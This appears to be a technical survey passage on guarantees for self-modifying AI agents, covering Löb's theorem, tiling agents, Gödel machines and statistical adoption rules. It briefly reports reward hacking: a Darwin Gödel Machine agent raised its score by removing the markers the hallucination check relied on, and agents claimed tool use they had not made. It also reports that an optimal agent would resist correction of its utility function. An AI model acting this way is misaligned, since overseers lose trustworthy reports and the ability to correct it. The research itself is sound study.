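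Shao and colleagues also followed two systems over time. Models that trained themselves on their own tasks for 200 steps gradually became less safe. Comparing each version only with the previous one could miss such a decline, because each change may be within the tolerance. A simulated customer-service agent was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its safety had suddenly collapsed. Comparing that version with the one from round 50 would have been enough to catch this. However, the test had only ten questions, so one answer changed the result by 10 percentage points.

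None of these agents had to keep its refusals when it adopted a change. They improved against one specification but got worse against another that nobody was enforcing.

### Would a rational agent prevent the drift itself?

A sufficiently rational agent might need no outside check, because it would not choose a successor that served its goals badly. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove a version of this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, at each step the agent chooses an action and the policy that will choose the next action. A utility function gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later steps count less.

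**Theorem.** If the initial policy is optimal, then at every later step the current policy chooses an action as good, by the original utility function, as the one the initial policy would have chosen.

Suppose a proposed successor would act worse after some observation. The agent considers every observation possible, so adopting this successor would lower the agent's expected value, and an optimal agent would reject it. The same argument then applies to the successor it does adopt, and so on along the chain.

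The theorem assumes that the agent foresees how each modification will affect its behaviour, and that it judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that ignored the effects of modification might damage itself by accident, and one that judged by its future utility function could adopt a function that gives every outcome the highest value. The theorem also assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility don't depend on the modifications themselves. Even then, the promise is weaker than refinement, because it covers only situations that the agent reaches. It also means that if the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

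No real agent is perfectly optimal. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, replace this assumption with a weaker one, that the agent's initial choice is within ε of the best possible expected value. They show that the expected loss from step t onwards can then be as large as

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ)),

and that some agents come within a factor of γ of this bound. The reason is discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)·δ at the start, and the assumption requires only that this be at most ε. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.27 after 100 steps and 15 after 500. After about 690 steps it reaches 100, which is all the value there is.

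Errors of knowledge have a different effect. An agent that optimises perfectly, but whose utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ), however many times it has modified itself. It keeps pursuing the same slightly wrong goal and has no reason to adopt a successor that pursues it less well. Tětek and colleagues prove similar limits on the loss from wrong beliefs and from discounting the future too heavily.

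The exponential loss is a worst case that typical agents may not suffer. The analysis assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no human corrects it. Whether an agent can trust a successor's proofs is a separate problem. The analysis does give a reason to keep an anchor version that can be restored. Wherever the initial policy is still within ε of the best possible value, restoring it loses at most ε in value and may recover much more.

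## Successors that can themselves approve successors

Guarantees along a chain of rewrites depend on comparing each new version with an earlier one. A self-rewriting agent may have to make this comparison itself, and the version it approves will then approve the next. A successor that manages an account could handle every payment correctly but have a lax rule for approving programs, and the version it approves could empty the account. A promise about a successor therefore has to cover how it approves its own successors.

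### The chocolate problem

In a post on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a writer using the name cousin_it reduces this to a toy problem. Someone asks a program X one of two questions:

- Would you like some chocolate?
- Here is the source code of another program, Y. Do you accept it as your successor?

X is a winner if it answers yes to chocolate, every program it accepts answers yes, every program those programs accept answers yes, and so on without end. Otherwise X is a loser. Answering yes to chocolate can stand for any property that should last, such as the payment agent paying nothing when the stop flag is set.

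Two winners are easy to write, called Hermit and Clone here (the names are not from the post). Hermit answers yes to chocolate and accepts no successor, so it can never improve. Clone also answers yes but accepts only programs with exactly its own source code, so it would reject a version of itself with one variable renamed. To accept more programs than Clone does, X has to prove things about what other programs do.

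### Löb's theorem

The proofs in this problem use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for proof by induction. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols that can be encoded as numbers, so PA can express statements such as "Y answers yes" and "there is a proof of A", which is written □A. For simplicity, the post gives X an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether PA proves any given sentence.

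PA is sound if everything it proves is true. Mathematicians generally believe that it is, so one might expect PA to prove □A → A for every sentence A: if there is a proof of A, then A is true. Löb's theorem rules this out:

**Theorem.** If PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

PA can therefore vouch for its own proofs of A only if it can prove A anyway. The argument needs three facts about provability:

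- If PA proves A, it also proves □A.
- PA proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B.
- PA proves that □A implies □□A.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "□L → A". PA can then reason as follows:

1. If L has a proof, then so does □L → A, because the two are equivalent.
2. If L has a proof, then so does □L, by the third fact.
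3. Combining these with the second fact, if L has a proof, then A has one too.
4. Suppose PA also proves □A → A. Then it proves □L → A.
5. But □L → A is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L. By the first fact it proves □L, and with step 4 it proves A.

If A is the false sentence 0 = 1, then □A → A means that PA never proves 0 = 1, that is, that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

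### Two rules that fail

The obvious rule is to require a proof that the successor is a winner. Prover answers yes to chocolate and accepts a successor Y if PA proves that Y is a winner. If PA is sound, Prover accepts only winners, so Prover is a winner too.

But Prover cannot accept itself. Suppose PA proved that Prover wins, and let Refuser be a program that answers no to chocolate. PA could then prove that if there is a proof that Refuser wins, Prover accepts Refuser, and since Prover wins, Refuser wins too. This has the form □A → A, where A is "Refuser wins". By Löb's theorem, PA would prove that Refuser wins, although it also proves that Refuser loses. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that Prover wins, and Prover must reject an exact copy of itself even though it satisfies the owner's specification.

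The post takes another approach from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, one strategy is to cooperate only with exact copies of oneself, which has the same weakness as Clone. Another is to cooperate whenever one can prove that the other program will. Two programs that use this second strategy do cooperate, by Löb's theorem, even if their code differs. Critch (2016) calls this "Löbian" cooperation much more robust, since it does not depend on how the other program is written.

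For successors, the idea suggests a relative guarantee. Naive answers yes to chocolate and accepts a program Y if PA proves "if Naive is a winner, then Y is a winner". It accepts itself, because PA trivially proves "if Naive is a winner, then Naive is a winner". Unfortunately, it also accepts every other program, including Refuser. The post attributes this to Löbian reasons but omits the proof, which is short. Take any program Y, and let A be the sentence "Naive accepts Y".

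1. PA proves that if A holds and Naive wins, then Y wins, because a winner accepts only winners.
2. So if there is a proof of A, there is also a proof that if Naive wins, Y wins.
3. But that second proof is exactly what Naive requires before it accepts Y. PA has therefore proved □A → A.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A. By step 1, it also proves that if Naive wins, Y wins, so Naive really does accept Y.

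Since Naive accepts Refuser, Naive is a loser. The statement "if Naive wins, then Refuser wins" is true, but only because its first half is false. Relative correctness has a similar weakness, since it places no requirement on a successor for inputs where the predecessor fails. In Naive's case, the predecessor fails because of its rule for accepting successors.

### Counting the steps to a loss

The post's solution refines the comparison by counting the steps in which a program can lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. A program is safe for n steps if it cannot lose in n steps or fewer, and it is a winner if it is safe for every n.

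Steps answers yes to chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, if Steps is safe for n steps, so is Y. The post proves by induction that Steps is a winner, provided that PA is sound:

- Steps is safe for one step, because it always answers yes to chocolate.
- Suppose Steps is safe for n steps, and take any Y that it accepts. PA has proved the comparison between them, and PA is sound, so Y is also safe for n steps. If every program that Steps accepts is safe for n steps, Steps itself is safe for n + 1.

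Steps is therefore safe for any number of steps. It accepts itself, since comparing Steps with itself is trivial, and it accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner.

The argument against Naive fails here because each acceptance uses up a step. If Steps accepts Y and is safe for n + 1 steps, it follows in PA only that Y is safe for n steps. Löb's theorem would apply only if it followed that Y is safe for n + 1 steps.

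PA still cannot prove that Steps is a winner. Such a proof would show that Steps never accepts Refuser. But PA can disprove the comparison Steps would need to accept Refuser, so Steps accepts Refuser only if PA is inconsistent. A PA proof that Steps wins would therefore prove PA's consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. An advantage of a relative guarantee over an absolute one is that Steps can still accept its own copy, because the comparison doesn't require PA to prove that either program wins.

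One reader of the post objected that a program Y could run X to completion and then refuse chocolate. Y would always take longer than X, so it would never lose in fewer steps, but it would still lose. The author replied that the steps count acceptances along the chain, not computation steps.

How much the rule guarantees depends on the first program that uses it. Suppose someone mistakenly builds a version of Steps that also accepts Refuser. That version is safe for one step but not for two, so it will accept any program that answers yes to chocolate itself, whatever successors that program would accept. The rule also protects only the chocolate. For example, Steps accepts Hermit, which will never accept an improvement.

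### Accepting no more than the predecessor

In the comments below the post, the author adds a rule, Subset, that someone called Wei had proposed by email. Subset answers yes to chocolate, and it accepts Y if PA proves that Y answers yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that Subset also accepts.

The argument that Subset wins is even simpler. If PA is sound, Subset would accept any program that its successor accepts. The same is true of every later successor, so Subset would directly accept every program in the chain, and it accepts only programs that answer yes. Subset accepts itself because every set is a subset of itself.

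The author reported finding a program that the step rule accepts and the subset rule rejects, but left it to readers as a puzzle. Here is one solution, with two programs that consult the oracle:

- Child answers yes to chocolate if PA does not prove 0 = 1, and otherwise no. It accepts nobody.
- Parent always answers yes to chocolate. It accepts Child if PA does not prove 0 = 1, and otherwise nobody.

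PA can prove that Parent wins, because whenever Parent accepts Child, Child answers yes. Steps therefore accepts Parent. Subset rejects Child, because PA cannot prove that Child answers yes without proving its own consistency. But Parent accepts Child, assuming that PA is consistent. Since PA is sound, it cannot prove that Parent accepts only programs that Subset accepts, so Subset rejects Parent.

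The table compares the six rules, assuming that PA is sound.

| Program | Accepts Y if | Accepts itself | Accepts every provable winner | Is a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermit | never | no | no | yes |
| Clone | Y has the same source code | yes | no | yes |
| Prover | PA proves that Y wins | no | yes | yes |
| Naive | PA proves that if Naive wins, Y wins | yes | yes | no |
| Steps | PA proves that Y is safe for as many steps as Steps | yes | yes | yes |
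| Subset | PA proves that Y answers yes and accepts only what Subset accepts | yes | no | yes |

### Proving that a proof will exist

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) tries to repair Prover, which fails because PA would have to show in advance that all of Prover's future proofs will be correct. Payor instead requires only that PA show there will be a proof whenever a new successor appears.

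We call a program certified if it answers yes to chocolate and, whenever it accepts a program Y, PA proves that Y is certified. The definition refers to itself only inside the phrase "PA proves that", so the self-reference is as harmless as that of the sentence L in Löb's theorem. Payor's bot answers yes to chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves that Y is certified.

To accept itself, the bot needs a proof in PA that it is certified. PA can prove this because the bot answers yes and accepts a program Y only if PA proves that Y is certified. The proof does not assume that PA's proofs are correct. We need that assumption only to show from outside PA that the chain is safe. If PA is sound, every program in the chain is certified and therefore answers yes.

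This is Wei's rule in another form. The bot accepts exactly the programs that PA proves to be certified, so "Y is certified" means that Y answers yes and accepts only programs that the bot accepts. Payor argues that the bot also accepts everything Prover accepts. This holds for programs that accept a successor only after finding a proof or finishing some other finite computation, as real programs do. Parent is an exception, because its decision depends on the absence of a proof.

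Payor describes the method as brittle and specific to this problem, and credits the idea to a post written 13 years earlier by someone called Giles. The bot wrongly rejects a program that accepts Y if PA proves that there is a proof that Y is certified. This program's rule resembles the bot's own, but PA cannot in general infer "a proof exists" from "there is a proof that a proof exists". Steps does accept this program. Its comparison may assume that Steps is safe for two steps, which implies that a program really answers yes if PA proves that it does. For a program that answers yes only if a certain proof exists, this supplies the missing inference.

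In the comments, a reader objected that a self-referring definition like "certified" usually has many solutions, so a bot would accept its own copies but not bots built on a different solution. The reader later withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

Another reader suggested that each generation need only keep accepting chocolate with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε shrinks fast enough with each generation that the whole chain stays almost certain to succeed. This resembles the shrinking budget that prevents drift when each rewrite may lose a little. Payor agreed that a realistic system may need high probability instead of proof, but asked why we should trust the probabilities. That seems a fair question, since an agent that misjudges its successors may also misjudge how often it does so.

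### What the step rule takes for granted

Both Steps and Subset are safe only if PA is sound, and neither proves that it is. This is a small assumption for PA, but it matters more if the successor uses stronger axioms. If ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, Steps will never accept a program that follows the step rule but uses ZF, which can prove more than PA. Suppose PA did prove the comparison. ZF proves everything PA does, and also that PA is sound, so it would prove first that Steps wins and then that the new program wins. ZF would therefore prove that the new program never accepts Refuser, and hence that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZF cannot prove this if it is consistent. An owner who wants the agent to adopt stronger axioms has to approve that change without a proof from the agent.

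The oracle is a smaller problem. No computer can decide in every case whether PA proves a sentence, so a real program would search for a proof for a limited time and reject the successor if it found none. It may reject some good successors this way, but the induction still works because it relies only on proofs the program has found.

This property is a toy example. We can often prove from a short program's text whether it outputs yes on a fixed question, and the result doesn't depend on anything outside the program. Whether a successor will defraud anyone depends on what it encounters in the world and on what counts as fraud. The step rule would preserve such a property along a chain of successors, but someone would first have to state the property in arithmetic and build a first version that has it.

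### Agents with goals

An earlier paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), describes the same obstacle in a more ambitious setting. It studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, goals included, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Such an agent acts only if it has proved that the action serves its goal. To build a successor that works in the same way, it has to infer that the successor's actions will be good from the fact that the successor will have proved them good. Löb's theorem blocks this inference, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. The parent can avoid it by using stronger axioms than its child, but then every generation has weaker axioms than the last, and after a fixed number of generations they can't be weakened further. One of the paper's workarounds adds an unknown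 number k to the axioms. As long as k is above 0, the parent may believe what its successor proves, but with k − 1 in place of k. No generation can work out how large k is, so all of them can use the same axioms. It is unclear what k would mean to a real agent. Steps also loses one step with each acceptance, although the chocolate post leaves open whether the two methods are related.

Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, explain why one would want proofs about a successor. An agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to judge the successor more abstractly. They call this the Vingean principle. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov but had good reason to believe it would try to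 win. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not reflect this principle, but that proofs about a successor do, because they can cover all its actions without predicting any. According to *New report*, the announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Fallenstein and Soares think real agents are unlikely to act on formal proofs alone, but defend proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning.

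In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to expected utility, partly because Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if it does not prefer to modify that version. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have committed to before it learned which situation it was in. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is another plan with the same outward behaviour and no modification. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits and then act as the altered robot would have. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent has chosen all its responses in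 advance and does not have to reason about a later version.

Demski and colleagues therefore also prove a theorem for agents that decide one situation at a time. Such agents can fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose an agent must press a button twice, with no memory of the first press, and earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too. The theorem assumes that such cases don't arise, that a modification changes only one other decision, and that the agent can tell how valuable its future choice will be before knowing what the choice is. They compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that it nearly violates the Vingean principle. They present all their results as sketches. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in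 Joint Argmax*, an unsigned note, argues that if the agent can underestimate the value of its future choice by ε, the appeal of a modification grows by at most ε.

### Changing the rule itself

Steps can replace its own acceptance rule, provided that PA proves the comparison. Most programmers would prefer to keep the rule out of the program's reach. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) takes a middle course. It describes a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs, in which each level determines how the level below works. A program may change the level above it if it supplies a proof that the change is a conservative extension, meaning roughly that it adds new behaviour without altering the old. The proof checker Lean verifies the proof. For instance, the system accepts a change that lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4), which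 previously had no meaning, gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

The requirement for changes at one level can also be changed, but only if the change passes the check at the next level up. Each relaxation of the rules therefore needs approval under rules that it does not affect. The small program that checks the proofs is outside this arrangement, and people have to trust it. Amin's open questions include the theory of repeated reflection, in which a system repeatedly reasons about its own proofs.

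## Guarantees about expected performance

An agent built around a language model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Its owner may care more about how often it succeeds than about what it is certain to do. A promise about the successor can then be about how its expected performance compares with the current agent's, and the owner can base that promise on a proof or on test results.

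### Refinement with probabilities

Ordinary refinement treats anything unpredictable as an open choice, so it cannot tell an agent that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 1% of the time. Carroll Morgan and Annabelle McIver extended the refinement calculus to programs that draw values at random. In place of a condition on final states they use a reward function f, which gives each final state a number, here between 0 and 1. The weakest precondition becomes a number too: wp(c, f) is the expected reward that c guarantees from a given starting state. The rule for assignments stays the same, and the rules for random and open choices are:

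- wp(c with probability q, otherwise d, f) = q · wp(c, f) + (1 − q) · wp(d, f)
- wp(either c or d, f) = the smaller of wp(c, f) and wp(d, f)

A run that never ends earns 0. If f is 1 where some condition holds and 0 elsewhere, wp(c, f) is the probability with which c guarantees the condition. New refines Old if wp(Old, f) ≤ wp(New, f) for every reward function f and every starting state.

On an unstopped request for 60, the payment agent Old pays either 0 or 50. Its successor Coin tosses a fair coin to choose between them. Coin refines Old on this request because the average of f(0) and f(50) is never below the smaller of the two. A successor that used any other odds would also refine Old. Once Coin is in service, however, a successor that pays 50 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise does not refine it. If f(0) = 1 and f(50) = 0, the expected value of f is 0.5 under Coin but only 0.1 under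 the new successor.

**Theorem.** Suppose Old and New always finish and have no open choices. If New refines Old, then every result has the same probability under both.

In the proof, f is a reward function with values between 0 and 1, and E_old(f) and E_new(f) are its expected values when the old and new programs start from the same state. Refinement gives E_old(f) ≤ E_new(f). Since 1 − f also lies between 0 and 1, refinement gives E_old(1 − f) ≤ E_new(1 − f) as well. Both programs always finish and have no open choices, so for each program the expected value of 1 − f is 1 minus the expected value of f. The second inequality therefore becomes E_new(f) ≤ E_old(f), and the two expected values are equal. If f is 1 for a single result and 0 for all others, its expected value is the probability of that result, so each result has the same probability under both programs.

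The argument needs both assumptions. If Old hangs with probability 0.1, New may produce any results with that probability. If Old has open choices, New's expected reward is only guaranteed to lie between the lowest and highest expected rewards that Old could have earned.

An agent that gives a particular wrong answer 10% of the time must therefore keep giving it exactly 10% of the time. The theorem is the probabilistic version of Back's result that refinement can never correct a deterministic program's wrong answer. The owner has to choose a reward before calling New better, much as relative correctness requires a specification.

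### What an average leaves open

Let the reward be 1 for passing a task and 0 for failing it. The owner can require New to do at least as well as Old on every task, or only on average. Suppose that both agents attempt the same 100 tasks:

| | New passes | New fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old passes | 65 | 5 |
| Old fails | 10 | 20 |

New passes 75 tasks and Old passes 70, so the average rises by 5 points. But New is not more correct than Old, because New's competence domain lacks five tasks that Old passes.

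Like reliability, the average depends on the mixture of tasks. If the five lost tasks come up three times as often, Old passes 80 of every 110 tasks and New passes 75. A promise to do at least as well as Old on every task would not depend on the mixture, but New would break it, and large rewrites of an agent like this will probably do worse on at least one task.

### Switching or continuing

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described an agent that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. The machine runs a problem solver and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial program, whatever it knows about its environment, and its utility, typically the expected total reward for the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

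utility of switching at time t > utility of not switching at time t.

Time t is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If enough time remains, the machine waits until t and then runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the machine may find if it keeps Old and goes on searching. Suppose the machine can expect a reward of 100 without any rewrite, 120 with the rewrite it has found today, and 150 if it waits for one that it would find tomorrow. The inequality becomes 120 > 150, which is false, so the machine should not be able to prove it and will wait. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is the general result that running an accepted rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. The left-hand side also includes future rewards, so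 a proof about one rewrite covers the effects of all the later rewrites it leads to.

Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent. The argument really needs them to be true, since consistent axioms can still describe the environment wrongly.

He also gives a version with ≥ in place of >, in which the machine changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not lower expected utility. A rewrite may therefore have disastrous results in an unlikely future if it does enough good in the others. An owner who objects can choose a utility function for the worst case instead.

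A proof does not have to calculate either utility. For instance, it may be easy to show that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is worth the moment it takes to install the change. But the machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks time. The Löbian obstacle may make this harder if the machine has to rely on proofs its successor has not yet found.

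### Tests in place of proofs

Usually nobody can prove that a new search tool will help a coding agent, because the effect depends on the language model and the task. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with benchmark results. The system started with one simple coding agent built on a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each of 80 rounds, it picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. This agent read the logs of its own tests, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

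The first agent solved 20% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and the best agent solved 50%. In a second experiment, on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the researchers replaced the language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%, so the gain did not depend on the original model.

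The system did not require a successor to perform at least as well as its predecessor. Two versions in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents, so a rule against any drop in score would have cut off this lineage. The owner can avoid this by letting the search keep weaker versions and applying the rule only to the version that goes into service.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make their agents hallucinate less, for example by no longer claiming to have used tools when they had not. They reported that one agent improved its score without solving the problem by removing the markers that the check relied on. A formal proof would not have helped, because the score did rise. Proofs and tests both support claims about the chosen reward, even if it is a poor measure of what the owner wants.

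Unlike Schmidhuber's comparison, a benchmark score also leaves out how well a version will rewrite itself later. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, access to the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate that value.

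### A lifetime budget for mistakes

If the 100 tasks are a random sample of what users ask, New may have gained ten and lost five by luck. If New is no better than Old, it is at most as likely as Old to be the one that succeeds on a task where only one of them does. There were 15 such tasks, and a fair coin tossed 15 times lands heads at least 10 times with probability 15%, so the rise of 5 points is weak evidence that New is better.

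Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, let an agent adopt a successor only if it passes a statistical test, and they limit the risk of error over the agent's whole life. The owner chooses a total budget δ. Attempt number k gets a share α_k, for example

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)).

With δ = 5%, the shares are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on. Their sum never exceeds 5%, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), and all but the first and last terms of the sum cancel. A failed attempt also uses up its share.

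**Theorem.** Suppose that, whatever happened before, the probability that attempt k accepts a successor no better than the current version is at most α_k. Then the probability of ever accepting such a successor is at most δ.

If the reward and the mixture of tasks stay the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent's expected performance never falls, however often it rewrites itself. The proof adds up the risks from each attempt, so the attempts need not be independent. A comparison that tolerates small losses does not provide this guarantee.

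The stricter promise requires more data. With 300 tasks in the same proportions, New would gain 30 and lose 15, and the probability of doing at least that well by luck would be 1.8%. This is low enough for the agent's first attempt but not for its second.

The guarantee fails if the owner keeps repeating an ordinary test as results come in until it passes. Wu and colleagues therefore also describe a test that works like a series of bets. An account starts at 1, grows by, say, 20% whenever only New passes a task, and shrinks by 20% whenever only Old does. If New is no better than Old, the account has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The owner can therefore check the account at any time and accept New once it reaches that level. For α = 2.5% the level is 40, which the account would reach after 21 wins in a row. If New gains 10% of tasks and loses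 5%, reaching 40 typically takes about 520 tasks.

In one experiment, a program that computes integrals chose among seven settings. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 histories of 40 rounds for each adoption rule:

| Adoption rule | Histories with an adoption that was no improvement | Final success rate | Comparisons per history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening on 8 tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
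| Separate 5% test for each successor | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Lifetime budget of 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The budget used almost nine times as many comparisons as screening to gain 2 points, and the separate tests did just as well. When the researchers required more accurate integrals, even screening made no mistakes.

A second simulation had four settings with different mixtures of good and bad proposals. With separate tests, 3.4% to 4.0% of histories included an adoption that was no improvement, and the lifetime budget cut this to 0.2% or less. But nearly all of the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect, and agents using the budget performed worse in the end in every setting because they also rejected more real improvements.

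Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier in this way. On 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images, the first candidate was right where the old version was wrong 3,941 times, and wrong where the old version was right 954 times. The system adopted the candidate, and accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The counts for the next candidate were 401 and 405, so the system kept the version it had. These two attempts show that the procedure can run, but they are too few to measure how often it errs over a long chain. The team no longer counts several positive results from its earlier experiments as certified improvements.

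The shares of the budget soon become very small, with α down to 0.045% by the tenth attempt. Suppose New has a 55% chance of winning each comparison and a 45% chance of losing. With at most 512 comparisons, no test at that level could detect the improvement more than 14.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence available at each attempt stays limited in this way, the agent will adopt only finitely many rewrites, even if good proposals never run out. Collecting more evidence at later attempts can avoid this limit.

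### Gains on failed tasks, losses on the rest

An agent that learns from its failures is likely to improve on tasks it failed, but the changes may do damage elsewhere. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, measure the two effects separately. They study agents that rewrite the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Each answer earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a separate check marks it as failed or not. The comparison uses these quantities:

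- Z is Old's failure rate.
- L is the contribution of failed tasks to the overall gain: Z times the mean change in reward on those tasks.
- D is the mean size of the change on retained tasks, the ones Old passed. Gains and losses both count as positive.
- δ is the largest D that the owner allows.

**Theorem.** If D ≤ δ, the gain in expected reward is at least L − (1 − Z)δ.

The overall gain is L plus (1 − Z) times the mean change on retained tasks. In the worst case, every change on those tasks is a loss, so the mean change is −D, which is at least −δ.

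In the example with 100 tasks, Z is 0.30 and L is 0.10, since New gains 10 of the 100. D is 5/70, because New loses 5 of the 70 tasks that Old passed. Setting δ to exactly this value gives

0.10 − 0.7 × 5/70 = 0.05.

This bound equals the true gain, because every change on a retained task was a loss. If the owner had allowed δ = 0.10, the guaranteed gain would be only 0.03. With δ = 0.20 the bound is −0.04, so no improvement is guaranteed.

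The bound can be far too pessimistic when results vary between runs. Suppose Old passes each task in 60% of its runs and New passes each in 90%. Each task then counts as 0.4 of a failed task and 0.6 of a retained one. The true gain is 0.30, but the bound is −0.06, because L is only 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and the bound subtracts 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the change on the retained part, even though that change is an improvement.

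### The two-gate rule

In practice the owner has only estimates of Z, L and D, with error margins e_Z, e_L and e_D. Cai and colleagues propose a rule with two gates and a safety margin. New passes if the estimate of L is at least a threshold τ, the estimate of D is at most δ, and

τ − e_L − (1 − Z + e_Z)(δ + e_D) > 0,

where Z now stands for the estimated failure rate. The left-hand side, called Δ, is the gain that the rule promises. The probability of adopting a successor whose true gain is below Δ is at most a level that the owner can set for each step.

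For example, let τ = 0.10, δ = 0.08 and Z = 0.30, with error margins e_L = 0.01, e_Z = 0.005 and e_D = 0.02. Then Δ = 0.09 − 0.705 × 0.10 = 0.0195, so an accepted successor gains at least about 2 points. Doubling the error margins would lower Δ to about −0.005, and the rule could not accept any successor.

Small error margins take a great deal of testing. In one example, Cai and colleagues assume 1,000 failed tasks, 2,000 recorded tasks and 20,000 runs of each agent on every task, which makes 120 million runs for a single decision. The promise also concerns the reward, not what the owner wants. If the two can differ by up to 0.01 on any answer, the guaranteed gain falls by 0.02, enough to wipe out the margin in the example.

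The promised gains add up over a chain of rewrites. If the owner keeps the total risk of error below 5%, for example, then with at least 95% probability the last version beats the first by at least the sum of the Δs of all adopted rewrites. The agent has to collect new reference data after each adoption, because the new version fails on different tasks. Since the reward cannot exceed 1, an agent that starts at 0.70 and gains at least 0.02 each time can adopt at most 15 rewrites. If the mixture of tasks changes, the guaranteed total falls by the sum of those changes, so a shift of 3% of the tasks per step would more than cancel guaranteed gains of 0.02.

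Cai and colleagues tested a validation rule of this general kind on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Three methods of generating rewrites produced 288 candidates. The target was an estimated L of at least 0.05 and an estimated D of at most 0.50, which is loose enough to allow some rewrites that make the agent worse overall. About a third of the candidates met this target in extra tests on separate tasks, but the rule accepted only two.

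The rule rejected one candidate for lack of data, though it was probably a real improvement. Its estimated L was 0.146 on the 48 validation tasks, but with so few tasks the lower limit of the estimate was 0.038, below the target. Further runs on the separate tasks supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points.

### Where guaranteed improvement stops

As an agent gets better, fewer failures remain to provide gains, while more retained tasks are exposed to possible losses. The two-gate rule therefore has a performance ceiling. It can accept further improvements only while the current version's expected reward is below

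1 − (1 − Z)δ − e,

where e combines several of the estimation errors. If every task is simply passed or failed, the expected reward is 1 − Z, and the condition becomes 1 − Z < (1 − e)/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.08 and e = 0.014, which fits the error margins in the earlier example, the ceiling is about 91%. At that level, even a successor that repaired every failure would gain less than 9 points, and the rule would set aside all of them for losses and errors that may not have happened.

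Cai and colleagues therefore give a second rule, which measures the candidate's actual losses on retained tasks and ignores its gains there. For the agent that goes from 60% to 90% on every task, the bound rises from −0.06 to 0.12. With enough data, this rule can accept improvements above the old ceiling. But the closer the agent is to a perfect score, the smaller the remaining gains and the harder they are to distinguish from losses. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case and for a given failure rate, halving the distance to a perfect score doubles the minimum number of test runs any reliable rule needs.

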